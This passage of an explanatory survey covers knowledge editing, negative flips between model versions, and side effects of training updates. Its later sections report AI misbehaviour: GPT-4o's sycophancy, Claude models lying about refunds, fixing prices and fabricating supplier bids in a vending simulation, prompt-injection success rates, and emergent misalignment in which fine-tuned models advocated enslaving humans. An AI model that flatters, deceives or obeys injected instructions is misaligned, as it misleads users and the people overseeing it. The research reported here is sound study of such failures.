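| Who was the previous prime minister? | Boris Johnson | Liz Truss |
| Who is Liz Truss's husband? | Hugh O'Leary | Hugh O'Leary |

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects. They collected 5,000 edits, with six kinds of test questions. One edit gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then be able to name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, give the professions of Prince's siblings, and name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should also include Carminowe when a question about Prince's siblings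 uses his full name, Prince Roger Nelson. It should still name his real sister, Tyka Nelson, and its answer about his mother should not change.

Three popular editing methods, tested on five models, usually changed the target fact but did poorly on most of these questions. Larger models handled the consequences better, while edits to well-known subjects led to more errors of logic. The best method put the new fact in the prompt without changing any weights, although this too left a lot of room for improvement. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) still found a large gap between recalling an edited fact and answering questions whose answers follow from it.

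ROME's design may explain this. If an editor stores "Sunak" under the key for the United Kingdom, a model asked which office Sunak holds looks up his own key, whose value may be unchanged. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) proposes using the similarity of two facts' gradients, which is closely related to the overlap *K*, to predict whether an edit to one will carry over to the other. If this is right, an edit spreads to facts with similar gradients, whether or not they follow from the edited one.

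### Damage to general abilities

Gu and colleagues tested whether editing harms abilities unrelated to the edited facts. They used eight tasks, including arithmetic reasoning, summarising and judging whether a text is positive or negative. A single edit to LLaMA-1 7B changed less than 1% of its weights but reduced its scores on all eight tasks to close to zero.

That edit used Knowledge Neurons, a method that looks for individual units linked to a fact and alters their weights. It was already the weakest at making edits in Meng and colleagues' comparison, so the collapse is weak evidence about better methods. But ROME also caused damage, though more slowly, with scores fluctuating and tending downwards over 10 to 20 successive edits.

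Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting, in which the edits change the weights so much that the model fits the new facts but gets worse at everything else. In GPT-2 XL, one ROME edit changed a tenth of the weights in the edited matrix by more than 17% of their original size. After 15 edits, more than half had changed by that much. Their remedy, RECT, keeps the 40% of changes that are largest relative to the original weight and cancels the rest. With RECT, the edited models kept over 94% of their reliability and generalization, improved on locality, and lost less of their ability to summarise and answer questions. Sentiment analysis remained a problem, and the tests covered at most 20 edits.

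RECT's benefit is fair evidence that unnecessary weight changes do harm. It is weaker evidence that overfitting is the full explanation, because the analysis used ROME on GPT-2 XL, not the edit that ruined LLaMA-1. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly compared with the shift in the model's answers.

More recent methods can cause the same damage without affecting the usual scores. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested five pairings of a model and an editing method, each with 1,000 successive edits. Three of the five fell to about the 25% expected by chance on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. MEMIT left a Qwen model at 60.5% but reduced a Mistral model to 24.3%. In all these runs, every edit still worked and the locality scores looked normal. The experimenters had estimated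 MEMIT's record of ordinary keys from fewer samples than its developers did, which may have made it more destructive. Even so, someone who ran only the standard tests would not have noticed the damage. Researchers have begun to build automated audits that look for changes further from the edited fact.

### Whether edits work in ordinary use

Reliability scores can also overstate how well edits work in ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct questions that a model had actually answered wrongly, then asked the questions again as an ordinary user would. On Llama-2-7b-chat, an average of only 38.5% of the corrections worked, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Results varied widely by method. A form of fine-tuning reached 61.1%, ROME 58.5% and GRACE 1.2%.

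Two practices in the older tests account for most of the gap. One is teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the correct preceding words before it predicts each word of the answer, so an early mistake cannot lead to later ones. The other is cutting off the model's output at the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues let Llama-3-8B generate text until it stopped on its own, ROME's success rate fell from 95% to 48%, or from 78% to 56% if the prompt included instructions for the task. Edited models often gave the right answer but followed it with repetition or errors. One kept repeating the name of Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, and another said that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd".

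A developer who keeps a model up to date will also make many edits over time. After 1,000 successive edits, fine-tuning had an average success rate of 40.5% across three models, while the other methods averaged about 2% to 4%, depending on the model. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits in one batch, but new facts arrive over months, and waiting for a full batch leaves known errors in place.

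Later edits can undo earlier ones, or accumulated edits can interfere with each other. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, distinguished these two problems by comparing the earliest quarter of a series of edits with the latest. Fine-tuned models did much better on the recent edits, which indicates that later edits had undone earlier ones. A method called WISE, which stores edits in a separate copy of some weights, did about equally badly on both, so interference is the more likely cause.

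### Newer repair methods

*IRepair* (Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues, 2025) is based on the software engineering practice of finding the faulty part of a program before changing anything. At each training step, it computes the gradient for each block (one layer's attention and feed-forward network) on examples of bad output. It then trains only the block with the largest gradient, using a KL penalty to keep the model's behavior close to the original. The selected block can change at every step, because errors may be spread over several blocks.

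On three GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models with 0.8 to 1.6 billion weights, IRepair reduced toxic language 43.6% more effectively than DPO and disrupted general performance 46% less. This supports training fewer weights at a time. However, Imtiaz and colleagues corrected a general behavior rather than individual facts, and they measured disruption by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text overall. Perplexity can stay almost the same while particular answers turn from right to wrong.

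*REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an unrelated method despite the name, is designed for long series of factual edits. It keeps the original weights and stores edits in copies of one weight matrix. For each question, it measures how strongly the question activates each copy, and uses the original matrix if no activation is strong enough. It trains similar edits together, tests whether they work, then deletes the copy with the most failures and trains a new one. The table shows scores on LLaMA-3-8B after 1,000 edits, where 1 is perfect.

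| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| MEMIT | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| GRACE | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| REPAIR | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

GRACE, which also stores edits outside the original weights, remembers almost every correction and harms nothing else, but its corrections work only when the question is worded almost exactly as it was in the edit. REPAIR has the best balance, yet about a third of its corrections fail, compared with 6% after a single edit. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 65.9% to 63.3% after 100 edits. The true success rate may be lower still. WISE scored 0.94 for a single edit in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but only 9% with the same model and questions under Yang and colleagues' realistic conditions.

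There may be a more basic limit on changing weights. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, point out that a model's internal vectors vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. (The lead author is Wanying Ren, no relation to the work of Yi Ren or Xiang Ren above.) They compare the push *c* that an edit gives in one direction with the usual size of the signal there:

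relative change = √*n* × |*c*| / σ

where *n* is the number of sampled vectors and σ measures their total spread in that direction. In one late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, σ is about 128 million times larger in the strongest direction than in the weakest. A push that would be imperceptible in the strongest direction can therefore swamp the signal in the weakest.

This alone doesn't prove that the model will answer worse, since later layers may not use the weak directions, and Ren and colleagues do not assume that those directions carry meaning. Their experiments are stronger evidence, because the methods that changed weights consistently damaged core abilities across simple and complex facts and different numbers of edits. A simple retrieval system, which looks up the new fact in an outside store and adds it to the prompt, beat all of them in every condition.

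Retrieval avoids damaging the weights because it doesn't change them, so the error remains. The correction works only if the system recognises that a question concerns the stored fact. If a rewording makes the search miss that fact, the model gives the old answer again.

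## Counting the answers that an update breaks

Developers usually release a correction in a new version of the model, along with many other changes, and judge that version mainly by its overall score. The score can rise even if the new version gets many questions wrong that the old one got right.

Each of those questions is a negative flip. A positive flip is a question that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right. Suppose the old version answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 740. The gain of 40 could come about like this:

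| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

Here the score rises because the 100 positive flips outnumber the 60 negative ones. The two scores alone would fit any number of negative flips from 0 to 260. If the two versions' right answers were independent, we would expect about 182 negative flips (26% of 700), so 60 would mean that the versions are fairly alike.

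The flip rate in this example is 6% when measured over all 1,000 questions and 8.6% when measured over the 700 that the old version got right. Researchers use both rates. The first equals the second multiplied by the old version's accuracy, so the two are far apart when that accuracy is low.

### The first counts

Researchers first counted negative flips in image recognition, and *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* applied the count to language models in 2021. For the paper, an Amazon team trained BERT, a small Google model, on classification tasks such as deciding whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates, then replaced it with other models trained on the same data. Across four tasks, the replacements broke 2% to 11% of all test answers. On the Quora task, a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points but broke 2.8% of the answers, eight times the net gain.

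In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) did the same with larger models that generate text. They replaced a base model with its successor, such as Llama 1 with Llama 2, and for each task trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on top of each model. On two multiple-choice tests, the updates broke between 2.5% and 11.6% of all answers. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, Llama 2 scored 72.9% and Llama 1 scored 72.7%, but there were negative flips on 10.3% of the questions.

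Echterhoff and colleagues also report flip rates above 60% for dialogue summaries, but there they counted a flip whenever the new summary had less word overlap with a reference summary than the old one did. If an update changed summaries at random, about half would score lower. From Llama 1 to Llama 2, 49% scored lower, while the average score rose slightly. These rates show that the summaries changed, but they are a poor measure of how many became bad.

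Negative flips were more common when the overall gain was small. This is partly arithmetic, because a much better new version makes fewer errors of any kind, and a very weak old version has few right answers to lose. Microsoft's Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school maths. Its successor, Phi 1.5, solved 30% and had negative flips on 2.0% of all problems, the lowest rate of the four updates on this test. But Phi 1.5 failed 59% of the problems that Phi 1 had solved, the highest rate of the four. On HellaSwag, the updates with almost no gain had the most flips by either measure.

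### Flips between recent releases

Sheng and Lu compared five pairs of successive open models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, released between December 2023 and April 2025. They ran the models with greedy decoding on two multiple-choice tests (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two maths tests (GSM8K and MATH) and two tests of writing short programs (HumanEval and MBPP). The table shows the percentage of the old version's right answers that the new version got wrong.

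| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 29.3 | 41.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 8.1 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 55.2 | 23.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | 24.7 | 47.2 | 4.9 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 12.9 |

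Even updates that raised scores a lot broke many right answers. Gemma 2 scored 14.2 points higher than Gemma 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, but it got wrong a quarter of the questions that Gemma 1.1 had answered correctly. The GPQA column overstates the losses. Scores on that test were close to the 25% that guessing would give, so many of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. The HumanEval rates are less certain because they rest on only 10 to 17 flips per update.

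Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, found similar instability in commercial models as recent as Gemini 3.8 Flash. (This is Chuting Yu, not the Yu of *Hallucination-R1*.) The models graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, and a grade was correct if it matched a human assessor's. Whether an update improved the grades could depend on the prompt. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini under a fixed prompt, exact agreement on one test set fell from 55.8% to 35.6%, but under another prompt, which split the judgement into smaller questions, it rose from 39.0% to 45.1%.

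Yu and colleagues give a regression rate of 6.7% for the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, which could be a share of all the judgements or only of those that Llama 3 got right. Llama 3 got fewer than a quarter of the judgements right, so if the rate is a share of all of them, Llama 3.1 got wrong about 29% of what Llama 3 had got right.

### Whether anything predicts a flip

If developers could tell which answers an update was likely to break, they could have people check those answers or leave them to the old version. Sheng and Lu tested two groups of warning signs, which they call signals. One group uses a single version:

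- **Confidence:** the probability the model gives to its answer.
- **Logit margin:** the gap between the logits of the two leading options.
- **Attention entropy:** how widely the model spreads its attention over the prompt.

The other group compares the two versions on the same question. It includes the KL divergence between their output probabilities, the change in the probability they assign to the same text (likelihood drift), and the distance between their internal vectors (representation drift).

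Sheng and Lu scored each signal by how often it ranked a question that flipped as riskier than one that stayed right. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The old version's confidence did fairly well on MMLU-Pro, scoring 0.74 to 0.84, so many of the questions that flipped there were ones the old version had been unsure about. On the two programming tests it scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and on HumanEval the scores for four of the five updates were within 0.06 of chance. For the much bigger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3, which they included as a boundary case, the score on MMLU-Pro was 0.30, so the answers Llama 2 was most confident about were more likely to flip.

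The new version's confidence was a better guide on multiple choice, at 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. Sheng and Lu therefore used it as the baseline and measured how much each other signal added. The others added little on the easier maths test. Likelihood drift and KL divergence helped more often on MATH and the programming tests, though on MATH the benefit was clear in only three of the five updates. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining the signals that compare versions rarely beat the best single one. Sheng and Lu suggest that confidence works best when the whole answer is one choice. A program can fail because of one mistake, even if the model wrote most of it with high confidence.

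One apparent exception is the divergence between the two versions' probabilities for the answer options, which scored from 0.94 to 1.00 on MMLU-Pro. But this result is close to circular, because if the old answer was right, any change of answer is a negative flip.

All these scores also depend on knowing which old answers were right, which nobody knows in ordinary use. Without that information, across all MMLU-Pro questions, the new version's confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63, probably because confidence is also low on the many questions that both versions get wrong.

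### Separating breakage from noise

Random sampling of replies can produce a flip even when the update changed nothing. Suppose both versions answer a question correctly 60% of the time. If each version is asked once, there will be a negative flip 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4) and a positive flip another 24% of the time.

Greedy decoding removes this source of chance but leaves small numerical differences. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen2.5 model on the same text both alone and in a batch of 32. Between the two runs, 62 of the 32,640 next-token choices differed (0.19%). All 62 were near-ties, in which the two highest logits were less than 0.05 apart. When they ran the text alone a second time, nothing changed.

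That rate is small per token, but the chance of at least one difference grows with the length of the answer. On GSM8K, 53.8% of complete answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes, though not necessarily in the final number. Training the model to keep its top two logits further apart reduced this to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

Hardware and number format also affect a model's output. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, got different greedy outputs from the same model and prompt in two common 16-bit formats. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that outputs vary with the type and number of graphics processors, and recommends 32-bit numbers, which are more precise but need more memory and computation. A fair comparison of two versions therefore keeps all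 of these settings the same. A single check can still mislead. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect at one text length but did at slightly shorter ones.

Repeating the test helps, as long as the tester compares individual answers. Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini model three times and found that overall agreement varied by less than 0.1%, which rules out noise as the cause of the large changes in score. This is weaker evidence about individual judgements, because flips in opposite directions could cancel out between runs, as they do between versions.

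Cacioli (*Beyond the Mean*, 2026) tested two of the updates that Sheng and Lu studied. He asked the versions before and after each update the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, ten times each with sampling on. For each question, he divided the change in the share of right answers by the change that random variation would typically produce. Clinical psychologists use this method to decide whether a patient has really improved. For Llama, a question had to gain or lose at least two right answers out of ten to count as reliably changed.

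| Update | Overall accuracy | Reliably better | Reliably worse | No reliable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 37.0% to 38.6% | 11.0% | 10.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 44.9% to 47.7% | 15.3% | 12.7% | 72.0% |

Even with ten runs per question, small net gains hid much larger changes in both directions. Some of that change is still luck, because the old version was lucky on some of the questions it did very well on, and those results will tend to look worse when retested. But luck would not concentrate the losses in particular subjects, and Llama 3.1 got worse at physics while Qwen3 got worse at law.

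Cacioli also swapped the version labels at random to see how many losses chance might produce, and Qwen3's 254 reliable losses fell within that range. This is weaker evidence against those losses than it may seem, because swapping the labels turns a large loss into an equally large gain. The check therefore mostly tests whether losses outnumber gains.

For the Llama update, he compared the ten-run results with a single greedy run. The greedy answer changed on 329 questions, but 25% of these were not reliable changes. It stayed the same on 42% of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. A greedy change can still matter when the ten-run test doesn't detect it. The correction to FLAN-T5 shifted the probabilities on the weight-loss question too little for ten sampled runs to register, yet it reversed the greedy answer, so the appropriate test depends on how people will run the model.

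Repeated runs can show that the new version behaves differently, but not that a particular fix is responsible, because training is also partly random. The Amazon team measured the effect of this randomness by retraining BERT on the same data with only the random seed changed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Between 2.3% and 4.2% of all answers turned from right to wrong, depending on the task. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, changing the seed broke 3.4% of answers, while switching to a larger model broke 3.2%.

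A developer can therefore isolate the effect of a fix by training the model twice from the same starting point, once with the fix and once without. If the version with the fix breaks 60 answers out of 1,000 and the version without it breaks 45, the fix accounts for only about 15 of the broken answers, although users will notice all 60. One such pair may not be enough, because the result can vary from pair to pair. When the Amazon team compared 20 old and 20 new copies of BERT on about 400 paraphrase examples, the average flip rate was 4.3%, give or take 1.5 points. With a large model, each extra copy means paying for the training again.

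### Ways to reduce flips, and what they cost

Keeping the old version would prevent every negative flip, and most remedies keep the new version close to the old one. The most direct remedy is distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's output probabilities. The Amazon team added a penalty for departing from the old model's probabilities, but only on training examples that the new model was currently flipping.

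They also tried an ensemble, in which five copies of the new model, trained with different seeds, vote on each answer. The ensemble doesn't use the old model. They argue that each copy makes some mistakes the others don't, and that voting cancels many of them.

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, mixed the two versions' weights after training:

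mixed weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × new weight

If a weight was 2.0 in the old version and 3.0 in the new one, an α of 0.3 gives 2.7. Raising α reduces the number of flips but eventually removes the new version's improvement.

Echterhoff and colleagues made what they call a compatibility adapter by copying the new version's adapter and training the copy further on the same task. This training pulls the copy's probabilities towards the old version's wherever it predicts the wrong next token, and towards the new version's everywhere else. The table shows one result for each method, as a percentage of all test questions.

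| Method | Update | Flips without it | Flips with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | BERT to a larger BERT, average of seven tasks | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Ensemble of five | The same | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Weight interpolation | RoBERTa with more training data, requests to a voice assistant | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Compatibility adapter | Llama 1 to Llama 2, HellaSwag | 10.3 | 6.1 |

Distillation requires running the old model during training, and it can increase flips. When the Amazon team retrained the same BERT on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, distillation raised the flip rate from 3.6% to 4.3%. The ensemble needs five times as much computation for every answer. Training 20 copies and keeping only the one with the most typical answers needs less computation per answer. This reduced flips almost as well on a paraphrase test but required 20 rounds of training.

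Weight interpolation is the least demanding method. It adds no computation when the model runs, and developers can adjust α without retraining. But it works only if the new version started from the old version's weights. When Schumann and colleagues trained a new version separately, mixtures partway between the two sets of weights had poor accuracy. The method also worked poorly when the update added new categories. On news articles, every mixture that was accurate enough had at least as many flips as ordinary retraining. The researchers tested only small classifiers, with at most 1,500 training examples, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for a chatbot.

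The compatibility adapter needs both versions in memory during training. In the Llama example, accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%, so some flips may have disappeared because the model made fewer mistakes. The adapter worked much less well when the old version performed far worse than the new one. From Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it prevented almost no flips on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by three points. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a related method for classifiers that protects the logit margins of categories the model has already learned, but the model may learn new categories less well as a result.

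These methods need a right answer for each example, but preference training, such as DPO, usually has only a judgement of which of two responses is better. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts a negative flip when a judge prefers the model's response from before the training to its response afterwards. With DPO, it also checks whether the preferred response in the training data has become less probable than it was at the start, which is the symptom of the squeezing effect. If it has, an extra term in the loss pushes its probability back up.

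On UltraFeedback, a collection of varied requests, GPT-4 Turbo judged that 39.9% of responses got worse with ordinary DPO, compared with 31.9% with FlipGuard. Distillation applied to every example did almost as well, at 32.2%. FlipGuard's advantage was larger on a Chinese set of questions about values and safety, where the rates were 53.6% with DPO, 41.9% with distillation and 28.0% with FlipGuard.

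These rates depend heavily on the judge. For the same ordinary DPO run on UltraFeedback, the flip rate was 24.1% when judged by Llama 3 70B and 55.9% when judged by a trained scoring model. Much of the damage on other benchmarks also remained with FlipGuard. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39.9% to 5.5% with DPO alone and to 24.7% with FlipGuard. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, FlipGuard improved most abilities but weakened reasoning.

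Developers can also leave the new version as it is and send risky questions to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with a fixed budget of 10% of questions, choosing those that a signal comparing the two versions rated as most likely to flip. They report three cases:

| Update | Test | Negative flips repaired | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | HumanEval | 29.4% | +1.8 points |
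| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MBPP | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | GSM8K | 26.7% | −0.3 points |

Routing a question to the old version repairs a negative flip but undoes a positive one, so catching nearly a third of the negative flips can still bring no net gain. Only the Gemma case shows a clear benefit, and its sample is small. The 29.4% is five repaired flips out of 17, and the net gain is about three programs. Sheng and Lu also chose the signal for each case after seeing the results, but a developer would have to choose before knowing which one works. Both versions also have to stay in service. Because these signals compare the two versions, both must process every question, including the 90% that the new version answers.

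## Side effects far from the subject of the fix, and attempts to predict them

Counting flips requires questions with known right answers. Some updates change how a model behaves across many subjects, for instance by making it flatter or mislead people, and its scores in maths or general knowledge may not show this. OpenAI and Anthropic have each described such a case in a model already in public use.

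### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a change to how ChatGPT used its memory of each user, and a new reinforcement learning score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. But people sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

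Suppose that training scores a candid reply 0.30 points above a flattering one, and that each of three changes to the training reduces that lead by 0.12. The candid reply still leads by 0.18 with any one change and by 0.06 with any two, but with all three it trails by 0.06, so training now makes flattery more likely. Someone who tested the changes one at a time would never see the reversal. OpenAI gave no results from leaving out one change at a time, so it is uncertain whether GPT-4o's training worked like this.

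The checks before release did not stop the update. The updated model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had probably contributed to the problem, so a flattering model could be expected to do well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the trial results.

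Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. These tests should catch sycophancy if it returns, but they won't catch other faults.

### Dishonesty and gullibility in Claude Opus

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, was trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, which are other AI programs that try to cheat or manipulate it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, reports that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty. Anthropic therefore left the training out of Opus 4.8, but removing it apparently had another side effect.

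The consequences appeared in Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Earlier Claude models had lied about paying refunds and formed price cartels. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and that the testers found none of the other deceptive behavior. But it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had and accepted prices about twice as high. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership".

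Anthropic attributes both the better conduct and the worse bargaining to the missing training. That is plausible, since the training had covered these skills, but Andon Labs found another likely cause for some of the losses. At its maximum effort setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. A model can only process a limited amount of text at once, so Opus 4.8 condensed its record of earlier events more than twice as often, and probably lost details each time. At a lower setting it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

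Honesty also improved outside the simulation. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. On four tests of factual recall, it gave the fewest wrong answers of the six models compared, mainly because it more often said it was unsure. But it also expressed unwarranted uncertainty on a test of social bias. On questions with a passage that makes the answer explicit, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 72.1%, and in about 97% of its errors, Opus 4.8 answered that the matter could not be determined. The two versions differ in other ways as well, so it is unknown how much removing the training contributed to any of these changes.

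Opus 4.8 also became more vulnerable to some kinds of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the model reads during a task, such as an email or web page. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the models could reason at length before acting and had no additional safeguards.

| Task | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Using software tools, up to 100 attempts | 6.0% | 9.6% |
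| Coding, one attempt | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Coding, up to 200 attempts | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| Operating a computer through its screen, one attempt | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Operating a computer through its screen, up to 200 attempts | 7.1% | 50.0% |
| Browsing the web, up to 10 attempts | 78.3% | 62.8% |

The largest change, from 7.1% to 50.0%, is based on only 14 test cases, with attackers succeeding in seven instead of one. The improvement in web browsing is also less certain than it appears, because professional testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which puts that model at a disadvantage in the comparison.

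Anthropic does not say why resistance slipped. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) strongly suspects that removing the training was the cause, because a model with less practice against adversaries will be easier to trick. Anthropic's figures also fit another explanation. Opus 4.8 less often mistakes harmless text for an attack, and a model that flags less text as an attack will usually miss more real ones. The two explanations may be connected, since the removed training may be why Opus 4.7 flagged text so readily. Comparing two copies of Opus 4.8, one trained with that material and one without, would show whether removing it lowered resistance.

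Business success and dishonesty appeared together again in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, as a step back towards the earlier deceptive behavior. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in August, Claude Opus 5 finished a competitive version of the simulation with a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids. Neither result identifies a cause. Lying to suppliers may be profitable, in which case training that rewards profit would tend to reward lying unless the scoring penalises it. Anthropic said in May that it was working on training that would improve business skills without this effect.

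### Training on insecure code

Researchers can isolate such effects better in laboratory experiments that change only one thing. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers the model advocated enslaving humans, and in others it gave malicious advice. The researchers called this broad change emergent misalignment.

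On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from the original GPT-4o. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is a better guide to the model's general behavior.

They also ran two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The responses in the second control contained the same kind of flawed code, so the change depended on the user's request as well as the flaws.

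Other narrow training data can have similarly broad effects. Fine-tuning on incorrect medical advice can make a model misaligned in general. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on outdated names for birds led a model to respond as if it were the nineteenth century.

One explanation is persona selection. During pre-training, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of writers and characters. Fine-tuning it to show one behavior makes it more likely to respond like characters who behave that way, and so to show their other traits too. Someone who secretly plants flaws in a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways, but writing flawed code for a class doesn't suggest malice. This explanation therefore fits the result of the security-class control.

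*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) represents a competing view, which Ye and colleagues summarise as ordinary learning that depends on the data. Ren and Sutherland's formula might explain how ordinary learning produces the same control result, since an example changes the model more when the target response was improbable beforehand. A model is already fairly likely to write insecure code when a teacher asks for it, so training on that example changes the weights little. A flawed response is much less likely when a user simply wants a working program, so each example changes the weights more. This reading is speculative, and it doesn't explain the most surprising part, why the change should affect answers about ruling the world. The two kinds of question would have to overlap strongly in their effects on the weights, and the obvious reason is that malicious people in the pre-training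 text tend to be malicious in several ways. The two explanations may therefore describe the same process at different levels.

### How one behavior comes to bring out another

If fine-tuning brings out traits that go together in the text a model has learned from, researchers should be able to create a side effect by writing text that pairs traits. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with invented characters. One, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Another is fascinated by quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity, and a third loves owls and acacia trees.

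For each character, they trained two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, on 1,000 documents about the character mixed with ordinary web text. This training used next-token prediction, as in pre-training. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and responses that showed only one of the character's two behaviors, such as the rubber-duck style.

The models showed the second behavior in none of their test answers after training on the documents alone or after fine-tuning alone. After both stages, they showed it in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and the character. For example, one model whose fine-tuning only taught it to explain science like a rubber duck began urging users to let their friendships fade.

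The link was fairly specific to the behavior in the documents. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to be interested in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics made it express the wish to conquer humanity in only 10% of answers, and fine-tuning it to be interested in artificial intelligence did so in none. Across all three characters, such substitute behaviors produced the second behavior in at most 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% for the behavior in the documents.

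Links could also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a new character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. No document mentioned both whisky and the rubber-duck style, but after fine-tuning on that style, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers. For the other two characters, the equivalent rates were 71% and 100%. A developer could not have found the link by searching the training data for a document that connected the two behaviors.

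Using a system prompt to request the first behavior from a model that had read the documents also produced the second in 45% to 56% of answers, depending on the character. Corrections made through a system prompt may therefore have such side effects too.

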